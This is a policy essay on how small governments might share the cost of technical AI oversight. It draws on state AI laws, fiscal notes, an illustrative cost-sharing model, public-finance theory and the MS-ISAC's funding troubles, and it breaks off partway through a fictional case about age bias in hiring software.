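# Pooling Technical Oversight of AI Across Small Jurisdictions

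## What AI oversight requires and what small governments lack

Governments pool a service when two or more of them pay for it or use it together, as neighbouring counties sometimes do with a crime laboratory. Many now have a reason to consider pooling AI oversight. Since about 2021, cities, US states and small countries have passed rules on AI systems, often without employing anyone who could check whether companies obey them. EU member states face a similar shortage of qualified staff in the national bodies that must enforce the EU's AI Act.

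Small governments are short of technical oversight capacity, meaning the staff, equipment, data access and legal knowledge needed to find out what an AI system does and act on the finding. A small jurisdiction here is a government too small to keep its own specialist AI team for the task at hand, so the label depends on the task. A town of 20,000 people is small for almost every task, and a state as rich as New York may be small for testing the world's most advanced models. Whether small governments can afford AI specialists by pooling their money depends first on which specialists they need, because "oversight" covers at least five different jobs.

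### Five tasks

Oversight starts with writing rules. Legislatures pass broadly worded laws, and agencies then have to decide which systems are covered, what a disclosure must contain and when a duty begins. Lawyers do most of the drafting, but they need help from someone who knows how the systems work, because a loose definition can cover much of the software in an office. When Colorado legislators rewrote the state's AI law in 2026, they exempted spreadsheets that require human analysis, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026).

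Evaluation means testing an AI system's behaviour directly. The evaluator picks a harm to look for, such as help with a cyberattack or lower scores for older job applicants, and builds test cases around it. Because many systems vary their answers to the same question, the evaluator runs each case repeatedly and scores the results. The hard part is working out whether a result reflects the system or the test. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions and no tools. Doing this well takes machine-learning engineers, statisticians, specialists in the harm (such as a virologist or a penetration tester), a lot of computing power, and access that the developer has to grant.

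An audit examines the company's records, procedures and claims about the system, and the work is similar to a bank examiner's. The auditor asks for the safety plan, checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, and looks for discrepancies between its public statements and its files. This requires at least one person who can read a technical test report and notice what is missing, but it does not require a laboratory.

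Governments also need to be ready to handle incident reports. When a company or a member of the public reports that an AI system has caused harm, an official has to log the report, store it securely and decide quickly whether it describes a bug or an emergency. Few of the people involved need to be engineers, but whoever makes that decision has to understand the report and be reachable on weekends.

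Lawyers handle most of the investigation and penalties. They need legal power to compel documents, a technologist who can tell them which documents to compel, and a witness who can explain the finding to a judge. State attorneys general already employ these lawyers.

Of these jobs, only evaluation requires many people with scarce research skills. The others need a few technical staff working with professionals the government probably already employs. A government that cannot do evaluations may therefore be close to competent at the other jobs, and a single figure for "AI capacity" would not show this difference.

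### Three things to oversee

The difficulty also varies with what a government is overseeing. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually define them by the computing power used to train them, and California's sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Only a handful of companies build such models, and they sell the same ones everywhere. Testing them is hard because it requires in-depth work, but local conditions hardly matter, since a model that can help write malware in Sacramento can also do so in Boise.

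Commercial AI products, by contrast, come from a great many vendors and include software that ranks job applicants, screens tenants or talks to teenagers. The harm often depends as much on the deployer, the company or agency that uses the system on people, as on the developer. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as a first in the nation, regulates automated hiring tools to combat discrimination. An analyst typically checks such a tool by comparing how often it selects people from different groups, which requires data on real applicants that the employer holds. For this work, a regulator needs statistical skill and the legal power to obtain data more than it needs machine-learning expertise.

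A government's own use of AI is the easiest of the three to oversee. The agency already has the contract, the records and the staff who use the system, and it can write testing rights into the next contract. Its main difficulty is knowing which AI systems it has. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff, vendors kept adding generative AI features to software the state was already running, and the state's Office of Information Technology has had to catalogue the systems and rate their risks.

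A mid-sized state might supervise its own chatbots competently and win a case against a tenant-screening company with a hired expert's help, but still have nobody who could tell whether a new frontier model makes it easier to produce a pathogen.

Even the easiest of these is under strain. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a November 2026 report from the national association of state chief information officers. The report found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives, but 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. These officials run government technology, so their answers describe how well states manage AI inside government. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state could test a company's product, where the shortage is probably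 worse.

### What the frontier laws require of regulators

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier models. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on 19 December, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The New York bill differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two close together. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) interprets the three laws as apparently coordinated.

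California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which are written plans for finding and limiting dangerous abilities in their models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. The law also protects whistleblowers, so the state can get information that hasn't gone through a company's lawyers. The Brookings Institution observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the big companies already claim to do.

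New York requires large AI developers to register with a new state office, publish their safety frameworks, file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office must also publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

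Illinois also requires an independent third party to audit each lab's safety practices, which Dunne says no other US jurisdiction does. Private firms then do the auditing, but the state still needs some expertise to judge whether an auditor was competent and independent. California is also moving toward independent audits of AI models, and StateScoop reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September 2026 to speed up a system for them.

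These duties consist of handling incident reports, auditing, imposing penalties and writing a few rules, all of which a state can staff. They don't include testing models, so the regulator sees each model largely through its developer's own testing. An official can compare a company's safety framework with its risk assessment and catch a company that skipped a test it had promised. Catching a company that ran the test badly is much harder, and the state would need evaluators, its own or someone else's, to do it.

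Because the laws are also similar, the same few developers will send much the same documents to California and New York, where separate teams will read them. Other states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those built around published safety frameworks.

### Two-fifths of a lawyer

Colorado's nonpartisan legislative staff publish a cost estimate, called a fiscal note, with each bill, which gives an unusually direct view of what the state sets aside for enforcement. SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered commercial AI products and government use of AI. Developers and deployers had to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination, carry out impact assessments and tell people when AI helped make certain decisions about them. The attorney general and district attorneys could seek up to $20,000 for each violation.

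Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) estimated that enforcing the law would require no additional spending. The Department of Law would review AI complaints alongside other consumer complaints within its existing budget. The trial courts would also need no more money, since the analysts assumed that companies would "abide by the law." A fiscal note counts only changes from current spending, so enforcement would still use existing funds, but the zero estimate means that nobody planned to hire an engineer.

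The only large cost estimate in the note came from an agency that had to comply with the law. Colorado's Judicial Department asked for $673,957 and 7.6 full-time posts, mostly for its probation service, because it read the statute as covering any work done inside an electronic system. The analysts read the definition more narrowly and allowed nothing. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) reports that a year later legislators gave the department half a post, out of seven requested, for a system that assigns risk scores to people on probation. Other agencies had received no dedicated money. The state had budgeted no new staff to enforce the law, which the department had expected to cost it over $600,000 a year in compliance work.

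Colorado has not yet enforced its 2024 law. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcing it, or any law amending it, until the office has finished its rulemaking and the court has ruled in *X.AI LLC v. Weiser*. Legislators drafted SB 26-189 to replace the statute with one centered on disclosure, notice to consumers and human review of decisions, whose main duties would start in January 2027. In July Dunne listed Colorado among the states where the federal campaign against state AI laws had rolled back or narrowed legislation.

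This time, Colorado Legislative Council Staff did find a cost. They estimated $56,286 to fund 40 percent of an assistant attorney general's position for one year to consult the public and write the rules, and nothing for the following year. The court has made the rules a condition of enforcement, so the state's first case must wait for them, among other things. The analysts expect that once the rules exist, the department will handle AI investigations alongside its other complaints as resources allow.

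Fiscal notes are very good evidence of what a state of Colorado's size intended to spend, but poor evidence of what good enforcement would cost, because they are forecasts and legislatures have reasons to prefer low ones.

### New York's office

New York is far better off. The governor's 2026-27 budget proposed $21.2 million and 32 new posts for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to the New York State Assembly Ways and Means Committee's *Yellow Book* (2026). The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and covers data brokers as well as frontier developers. That is about $660,000 a post, well above any likely salary, so the sum presumably also covers computer systems, contractors and start-up costs.

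The office has gained staff more slowly than funding. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill creating the office in March 2026. The state announced its first full-time hire on 21 September, a few weeks before developers were due to begin registering and a little over three months before enforcement starts in January. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, will serve as deputy director. Spangler mentions no engineers. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first choice for a job that consists mainly of reading filings, and the office can borrow staff from its parent department, which had a proposed headcount of 1,493.

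That parent agency may be New York's biggest advantage. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told legislators that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS." Asrow, then the department's acting head, had earlier run its supervision of virtual currency companies, tripled that team and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. Asrow was asking for money and had reason to choose a flattering precedent. The comparison is also imperfect because the department licenses virtual currency firms and can examine them routinely, whereas frontier developers only register and file. Still, the precedent suggests that a large regulator can develop a technical specialty when it already has examiners, enforcement lawyers and an industry under its supervision. Few states have a financial regulator of that size.

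### The scale of a full evaluation team

Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a government needs to evaluate frontier models seriously. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the latest annual report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also lists policy, operations and strategy teams with people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. The institute's research leaders have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

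Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, or about $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). At that exchange rate, the planned £60 million is roughly $80 million a year, nearly four times what New York proposed for an office that also polices data brokers.

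Oversight also requires access to models. The institute tests models under access agreements it negotiated with the major developers, and a company has more reason to share unreleased models with a national government than with a county or a small state. A pooled body would have to secure that access as well as pay salaries.

The US equivalent is a weaker benchmark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal division that assesses new AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its staff were also reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Congress has considered making it larger and more permanent. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal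 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for it. An authorisation does not itself provide money, and the draft is still a discussion text, but the figure is useful because it is in the same range as the British budget.

For now, a state that hoped to rely on federal test results would find few to read.

These sums apply only to frontier models. A unit that checked hiring software for bias might manage with a few statisticians, a data protection lawyer and someone to run the tools. Treating $80 million as the minimum cost of any AI oversight would discourage small governments from work they could afford.

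### Going it alone

Instead of pooling, each government could hire its own technologists, and the attorney general's office is the natural place to put them. It already has investigators, powers to demand evidence and a consumer-protection law that covers misleading or harmful AI products. On 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and supply technical expertise to investigations across the office. It will also help to enforce state laws on how chatbots handle suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and fake intimate images, StateScoop reports. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. James's office has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal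 AI development, which is a cheap way to learn things that no outside test would reveal.

New York can therefore afford two specialist bodies, one to receive the filings and one to bring the cases. Colorado's figures give a rough idea of what a smaller state could do. The state estimates that legal staff cost about $141,000 per full-time year, including overhead, and a good machine-learning engineer would cost more. A state of that size could hire two or three technologists for its attorney general if legislators chose to. This would greatly improve its investigations, because the office would then have someone who knew which records to demand. Most counties and cities could not justify hiring even one technologist, because they would seldom have enough cases to fill the job.

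Two or three people also have a narrow range of skills. A statistician who can show that a hiring tool disfavours older applicants is unlikely to know how to test a chatbot's responses to a suicidal teenager, or how to judge the quality of a developer's cybersecurity test. If one of them leaves for a private employer, the office loses a third or a half of its expertise.

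## What sharing a technical team saves, and how to split the bill

The two or three technologists a mid-sized state might hire would cost about the same whether they tested two products a year or ten. An AI testing team's fixed costs cover secure computers, testing software, lawyers to negotiate access with developers, and salaries for people with different skills. Each test adds variable costs, mainly computing time, test data and fees for outside specialists such as clinicians.

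Because a technical team has fixed costs, a government with little to test pays a great deal per test. Sharing a team spreads those costs over more work. Any number of governments can also read the same test report at almost no extra cost, whereas a shared fire engine can serve only one town at a time.

How much of a report governments can reuse depends on the product. One report on a frontier model serves every state until the developer releases a new version. A report on hiring software is less reusable because the results depend on each employer's applicants and settings. A second government could reuse the test method and code, but someone would have to run the tests again on local data.

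### Alone and together

A government that works alone pays F + v·q a year, where F is the fixed cost of a team, v is the cost of each evaluation and q is the number of evaluations the government needs. If n governments share one team, together they pay F + v·Q + k·n, where Q is the number of distinct evaluations they need and k is each member's cost of coordination. A product that all of them want to test counts only once in Q. Coordination requires each member to appoint someone to deal with the team, attend meetings, argue about what to test next and pay lawyers to check the agreement.

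In a purely illustrative example, five governments each need four evaluations a year. Three cover products that all five want to test, and the fourth covers a local matter. A team costs $3.0 million a year, each evaluation costs $0.1 million, and coordination costs $0.2 million per member. Alone, each government would pay 3.0 + 4 × 0.1 = $3.4 million, or $17 million for all five. Together, they would need only eight evaluations, three common and five local, and would pay a total of 3.0 + 8 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = $4.8 million.

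Of the $12.2 million difference, $12 million comes from paying for one team instead of five. Reusing reports avoids 12 evaluations and saves $1.2 million, which in this example is only slightly more than the $1 million cost of coordination. The result assumes that a team able to handle four evaluations can handle eight. If the shared team had to be 50% larger, the total would rise to $6.3 million, still far below $17 million.

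Pooling saves money unless each member spends nearly as much on dealing with the shared team as it would on a team of its own. The pooled bill in millions of dollars is 3.8 + 5k, where k is each member's spending on coordination. It reaches $17 million, the cost of separate teams, when k is $2.64 million.

The $12.2 million saving is measured against five separate teams, but a small government's real alternative is usually no evaluation at all. If only the largest of the five would ever have hired a team, pooling raises total spending from $3.4 million to $4.8 million, and the extra $1.4 million gives the other four governments the evaluations they need. That may be a very good purchase, but it won't shrink the budget. Split by population among members with 16 million people in total, the $4.8 million comes to 30 cents a resident. At that rate, a state the size of Colorado, with about six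 million people, would pay $1.8 million, roughly thirty times what its analysts allowed for writing the rules under its new AI law.

The example also describes a modest team that tests commercial products. Frontier testing would still be expensive for five small governments sharing the bill. If F were $80 million, roughly what Britain plans to spend on its AI Security Institute, a member with one million people would owe over $5 million a year.

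### Splitting the bill

The simplest split is for each member to pay an equal $0.96 million. That comes to 12 cents per resident for the government with eight million people and 96 cents for a government with one million. Splitting the bill by population makes the cost per resident the same. The third formula in the table below charges every member a flat $0.3 million and divides the remaining $3.3 million by population.

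| Population | Alone | Equal split | By population | Flat fee, rest by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | $3.4m | $0.96m | $2.4m | $1.95m |
| 4 million | $3.4m | $0.96m | $1.2m | $1.13m |
| 2 million | $3.4m | $0.96m | $0.6m | $0.71m |
| 1 million | $3.4m | $0.96m | $0.3m | $0.51m |
| 1 million | $3.4m | $0.96m | $0.3m | $0.51m |
| Total | $17.0m | $4.8m | $4.8m | $4.8m |

The population formula happens to charge each of the two smallest members exactly what it adds to the cost, which is $0.1 million for one local evaluation and $0.2 million for coordination. The larger members therefore don't subsidize them and wouldn't save money by leaving. If the three largest formed their own pool, they would pay 3.0 + 6 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = $4.2 million, the same as now. The two largest would pay $3.9 million by themselves, against $3.6 million now. No other group can lower its bill by leaving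 either, because every member pays at least what it adds to the cost. Game theorists say that such a split lies in the core.

Under a population-based split, a smaller member would pay less than the cost it adds. Suppose a government with 200,000 people joins and also needs one local evaluation. It adds $0.3 million to the cost, but its share by population is only about $63,000, so the others pay the remaining $237,000. They may be happy to do that, but they should know that it is a subsidy. A flat fee of $0.3 million would prevent the subsidy, but it would charge the small government $1.50 per resident.

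None of these formulas protects the group when a large member leaves for reasons other than cost, such as a budget crisis or a new governor. Losing the member that pays most would do the most harm, because the pool's fixed cost is high. If the member with eight million people withdrew, the pool would save only $0.3 million but lose $2.4 million in income. The other members' bills would rise from 30 cents to 56 cents a resident, and some of them might then leave too.

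### Charging the companies

Governments could also charge the firms whose products they test, as air districts do with permit fees and many countries do with bank supervision. The companies that create the need for testing would then pay for it, legislatures would have less reason to cut the budget, and member governments would have less to argue about.

Because most of the team's cost is fixed, charging each company only for its own test would bring in $0.8 million of the $4.8 million. To cover everything, the team would have to charge $0.6 million for each of the eight products. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a small vendor of tenant-screening software might stop selling in the five jurisdictions. Charging by revenue would cost small vendors less, but it would make the team dependent on a few large companies, giving them some influence over their testers. Members would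 also need legal authority to impose the fee, which most city governments probably lack for products made elsewhere.

The case for fees is strong for frontier models, because they come from a few rich companies. For commercial products, a mixture seems more sensible, with governments paying for the team and companies paying for some of the work on their own products.

### Clubs, boundaries and local tastes

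Economists studied these problems long before AI systems needed testing. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) deals with goods that a group can share while keeping others out, such as a swimming pool. Every new member reduces what the others pay but also makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the saving from another member would just make up for the extra crowding.

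Any number of members can use the same test report, but meetings get harder as more members join. With k fixed at $0.2 million, the cost per member in the example is 3.3/n + 0.3, which keeps falling as membership grows. In practice k probably rises with membership, because each newcomer brings priorities that the rest have to accommodate. Suppose k is $0.04 million times the number of members, which is still $0.2 million with five members. The cost per member then falls from $0.96 million with five members to about $0.83 million with nine, then rises, reaching $1.07 million with 20. The best size therefore depends heavily on how members make decisions, and a body that lets its director run the work can be larger than one in which everyone votes on everything.

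Buchanan's theory also assumes that a club can keep out people who do not pay. A testing unit can do this only partly. It can keep a report confidential, but once a member sues the vendor or publishes a warning, residents of non-member states benefit too. The vendor may also fix the product for everybody. A government that expects others to do the testing can therefore save its money by free riding, and if enough governments do this, the team never forms. The usual remedy is to give members something outsiders cannot have. A testing unit can offer a say in which products it tests first, staff time for a member's own investigation, and the data behind its reports.

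Mancur Olson argued in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969) that the people who benefit from a public service should be the same people who pay for it. If others benefit too, the payers will buy too little, because they count only their own share of the benefit. The five governments in the example hold about 5% of the US population, so if they paid for a thorough test of a frontier model, about 95% of the domestic benefit would go to people elsewhere in the country. On Olson's principle, the national government should pay for that test, a region should pay to examine a product sold only there, and a city should pay to check its own chatbot. Because the federal testing centre is so small, a pool of states that tests frontier models would be paying in the national government's place, and would probably spend less than the country needs.

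The main argument against pooling comes from Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem applies to a public service that costs the same per unit whether a central or a local government provides it, and that benefits only the locality receiving it. Under those conditions, letting each locality choose its own level of service is at least as good as giving everyone the same level, because people in different places want different things. Testing meets neither condition, since a shared team is much cheaper and the benefits reach other localities. Deciding what to do with the results comes closer to meeting both. Boise and San Francisco may reasonably differ on how large a gap between older and younger applicants is tolerable, or whether to use a given tool at all, and deciding these questions locally costs little.

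If the shared team in the example tested only the three common products, the bill would fall from $4.8 million to $4.3 million. That saving of about a tenth does not look worth losing the five evaluations that the members chose for themselves.

### What sharing has saved in practice

Most of the evidence on cost comes from municipal services such as waste collection, and it is less encouraging than the arithmetic. *Does Inter-Municipal Cooperation Really Reduce Delivery Costs?* (Bel and Sebő, 2019) reviews 18 of the 29 statistical studies its search found, keeping those that measured costs in a comparable way. They contained 111 estimates from six European countries and the United States. Cooperation saved money in nine of the studies, had mixed or insignificant results in seven, and raised costs in two.

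The meta-regression treats each estimate as a data point and tests which features of a study are associated with finding savings. Studies of smaller municipalities were more likely to show savings, which fits the idea that a large city has already spread its fixed costs. The average municipality in the data had about 21,000 people. Savings were also more likely where municipalities handed power and money to a higher tier of local government, such as the Catalan *comarques*, than where they ran the service jointly through contracts or companies.

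One explanation for the second result is that when a company has several owners, often nobody watches it closely, because each owner leaves the job to the others. Bel and Sebő describe Norwegian research in which jointly owned waste companies lost more to inefficiency than they gained from scale. In Norwegian fire services, savings shrank as the number of partners grew, which is what a rising k would produce.

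The result on delegation is statistically strong, but it does not give an average saving in money. The dependent variable is the t-value, which measures how clearly an estimate differs from zero, so the analysis indicates only where savings are easier to detect. Bel and Sebő also found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published, although correcting for this did not change their conclusions. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 18 studies concern solid waste, and eight of the nine that showed savings cover waste collection in Spain or the Czech Republic.

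American evidence covers a wider range of services. *It depends on what you share* (Aldag, Warner and Bel, 2020) compared the costs of 12 services in New York State municipalities that did and did not share them. Sharing was associated with lower costs for five services: solid waste, roads, police, libraries and sewers. It made no difference for five others, including fire, water and ambulances, and was associated with higher costs for planning and zoning and for services for the elderly. Costs kept falling over time only for solid waste, roads, police and libraries. Higher costs don't necessarily mean that sharing failed, since some municipalities share to improve a service or coordinate across a region. But planning and zoning, which cost more when shared, is the closest of the 12 to regulation, because it consists largely of professionals applying rules to individual cases.

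Denmark provides a cleaner test, although of merger, which is a more drastic measure. Studies of voluntary cooperation or merger are weaker because the municipalities that choose it may differ from the others to begin with. In 2007 a single national reform cut Denmark's municipalities from 271 to 98, leaving 32 unchanged. *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues, 2016) compares the change in spending in merged municipalities with the change in the rest over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. The overall effect was nil. Savings in some areas offset higher costs in others, and for most services size made no difference. The reform also had substantial transition costs.

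The cost model may explain why these results are so mixed, and why AI evaluation may do better. Collecting rubbish or caring for the elderly takes labour in proportion to the number of households, so F is small compared with v·q. One town's collection also can't serve another, so Q is the sum of what each member needs. The saving is then (n − 1)·F − k·n. If a service has a fixed cost of only $0.2 million, and coordination costs $0.2 million per member, five governments lose $0.2 million by sharing it. AI evaluation has a large F and some overlap in Q, both of which make sharing more likely to save money.

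That argument rests on how costs are structured, and no one has yet measured the savings from a shared AI testing unit. Bel and Sebő's results support the argument only a little. Services that need specialised assets or have hard-to-manage contracts appeared to gain more from cooperation, and AI testing has both features. But Bel and Sebő call this finding preliminary, and Aldag and colleagues saw only a limited role for economies of scale even in services with specialised assets. The municipal evidence probably applies quite well to the other oversight jobs, such as reading complaints or drafting rules, and it gives little reason to expect large savings there.

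Savings from sharing can take time to appear. Dutch municipalities that merged their tax departments sometimes paid more at first and less later, according to Bel and Sebő, and in Italy the savings from joining a municipal union grew for up to six years. A legislature that judged a shared unit after one budget cycle might close it before the savings appeared.

### When the main payer leaves

The closest thing small American governments have to a shared technical team is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a cyber-defence service run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. It warns members about attacks, helps them respond, supplies sensors that detect intruders and keeps a monitoring centre open around the clock. For about two decades, the federal government paid for most of this and members paid nothing.

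The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) describes a $10 million cut in March 2025, about half of the centre's budget, and the end of its remaining federal funding that September. Accounts of its budget differ. Smart Cities Dive gives an operating budget of $27 million for fiscal 2025, whereas Cybersecurity Dive reported in October 2025 that the federal agreement was worth $48.5 million a year, which presumably included other services. The Trump administration called the centre's work redundant, but its members and independent experts disagreed. The Center for Internet Security covered part of the gap, spending about $1 million a month, and began charging fees.

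The fee schedule is a cost-sharing formula that bases prices on the payer's size. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*, an organisation with a budget under $25 million pays at most $1,495 a year, and one with a budget over $1 billion pays $29,995. A state can instead buy membership for every public body within its borders, which costs $175,000 for a state with under a million people and $850,000 for one with 15 to 25 million.

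On both scales, fees rise more slowly than the payer's size. A state of 20 million pays about 4 cents a resident, while a state of 700,000 pays 25 cents. A town with a $2 million budget pays about 0.07% of it, roughly 25 times the share that a billion-dollar county pays. The formula therefore falls between an equal split and a proportional one, and small members pay more than they would under a proportional split.

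The centre had 18,574 members, including every state, on the day the federal money ran out. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a loss of about 70%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. About 2,700 local bodies had joined individually, and another 2,895 belonged through statewide memberships that 15 states had bought. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their coverage as a result. Kentucky left after reviewing its own programmes and deciding that membership was not worth the price. The Center for Internet Security has advertised a figure of close to 28,000 organisations, but that includes every body eligible under a statewide membership, whether or not it has enrolled.

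Even a $1,495 fee was a significant expense for some offices. Governing quotes a Florida county's elections supervisor as saying that finding an extra $1,000 is "nearly impossible" in some jurisdictions. The centre offers organisations in the lowest tier a free first year if they can show hardship, and by June 2026 it was subsidising 254 of its 1,592 members in that tier. The other 1,338 would bring in at most $2 million a year, or about 7% of the $27 million operating budget. A pool that wants to keep its smallest members could therefore waive their fees quite cheaply, provided that serving them costs little and somebody else covers the fixed cost.

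The change also led to free riding, as the theory predicts. Many local governments told the centre that they were waiting to see whether their state would buy a membership for everyone. To discourage this, the centre promised to refund part of the fee if the state later did so. It also delays the information it gives to outsiders. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, non-members receive scrubbed versions of its threat reports about two weeks after members do. Its leaders have been reluctant to restrict non-members further. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes a free programme that lets any organisation meet its peers and use the centre's data, and the centre was still deciding what help to give non-payers after an attack.

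When members leave, those who stay can be worse off, because the centre learns about attacks from its members' reports and sensors. Its chief executive, John Gilligan, conceded in 2025 that quality might drop slightly, but said the following June that it had not. A shared AI unit would have the same problem with incident reports and complaints, which become more useful as more governments send them in, but not with test reports, which are just as good when fewer governments read them.

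Federal grants might have helped with the cost, but from August 2025 the government barred states and towns from spending its main cybersecurity grant on MS-ISAC memberships. In July 2026 it eased the rule to allow them to buy individual services, but not to pay membership fees that bundle those services, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). An undated press release from the Center for Internet Security, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says the grants can now pay for membership too. Senator Mark Warner has also proposed restoring MS-ISAC's own federal funding, as GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reported in June.

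The parallel with AI oversight is close in some ways, since the same small governments would be sharing a technical service with mostly fixed costs. But the centre's troubles came partly from introducing fees after many states had set their budgets and members had got used to paying nothing. A unit that charged from the start would avoid that shock. However, a town has much less reason to pay for a test of somebody else's chatbot than for cyber defence, since a cyberattack can shut down its own water system. If a few thousand dollars was enough to drive towns away from cyber defence, an AI unit should probably not depend on town fees at all, and should seek funding from states or companies.

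### Cheaper testing

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of a testing team's work. They write test cases, run them thousands of times, score the answers and draft the report. If they make the fixed cost F small enough, a government could do its own testing, and sharing a team would save less.

Suppose that agents cut the fixed cost in the example from $3.0 million to $0.6 million and the cost of an evaluation from $0.1 million to $0.02 million. A government working alone would then pay $0.68 million, and five of them would pay $3.4 million. The pooled bill would be $1.76 million. Pooling would still save almost half, but the saving would shrink from $12.2 million to $1.64 million, and coordination would make up more than half of the pooled bill. A mid-sized state might well pay about $0.3 million more to work alone and avoid the meetings. At these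 prices, pooling would lose money only if the fixed cost, F, fell below $0.19 million, about the cost of one engineer.

Whether F will fall that far depends on which part of it agents can replace. Some early evidence comes from cyber defence. After its budget cut, the MS-ISAC reduced its staff and automated tasks such as welcoming new members, who now take a self-guided tour of a web portal. In September 2026 its parent began a pilot with OpenAI to test whether AI can help state and local governments spot weaknesses and decide which to fix first, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) describes a similar offer made in June, under which up to 100 government bodies would use Anthropic's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities automatically.

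In both programmes, governments check their own systems with AI tools supplied by the developer. This is fine for cyber defence but awkward for oversight, because a regulator that relied on free credits from Anthropic to test Anthropic's models would depend on the company it was supposed to check. It would need at least one other developer's model to compare results, and someone who could notice the testing agent's mistakes. An agent that asked the wrong questions may wrongly report that a chatbot is safe, and a state with no technical staff could not tell that the report was wrong.

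The remaining costs are mostly human and legal. Somebody has to negotiate access to an unreleased model, protect the company's secrets, judge whether a result is meaningful, and defend it when the company objects. Agents do little to reduce these costs, but governments can share them. Cheaper testing therefore weakens the case for pooling most when access is easy and the method is standard. For example, a state could reasonably check a hiring tool by itself if the employer has already handed over the data. For frontier models, access and judgement make up more of the cost, so a small government would gain less from having its own agents.

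## From a shared test to a local penalty

A government that shares a testing team still has to get access to the system, interpret the result and act on it, and a case can fail at any of these points. Suppose five states share an evaluation unit, and employers in all five use the same software to screen job applications. The software scores each applicant, and employers interview only people above a cut-off. In State A, the labour department starts receiving complaints from applicants over 40 who never get interviews. The states, the software and its figures are fictional.

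### The request and the queue

State A sends the unit a request that names the product, the version, the suspected harm and the date by which the state needs an answer, because the legal time limit for bringing a case may already be running. The unit replies with a place in the queue and a draft test plan. Vague requests waste time, so the question should be specific enough to test, such as "Does the software reject qualified applicants over 40 more often than younger ones?" rather than "Is this software fair?"

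Before settling the plan, the unit should ask the other four members whether their employers use the software and what they would need to know. Adding a measurement at this stage takes almost no extra work, but adding one later can mean starting again. The unit should also turn some requests down. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would first ask whether this use of the system needs an independent evaluation. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs one.

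The members also need a written rule that ranks queued requests by the severity of the harm and the legal deadline, because a member that pays half the bill will expect to go first. Delay does the most damage where the law treats a missed deadline as approval. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that federal testers examine the most capable models before release, but that developers be free to release them if the testers ran out of time. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement binds least when the testers have the least capacity. A unit with five clients would often be short of capacity.

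### Getting access

To run the test, the unit needs a working copy of the software, the vendor's technical documents, and logs that show who applied and who got through. The vendor has the software and documents, and employers have any logs that were kept.

The main legal gap is that a unit five states create by contract can neither demand records nor impose penalties. Both powers belong to the individual states, and the attorney general or a regulator usually holds the power to demand records. To get records, the unit can ask for the company's consent, or a member state can issue a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) and hire the unit as its technical expert.

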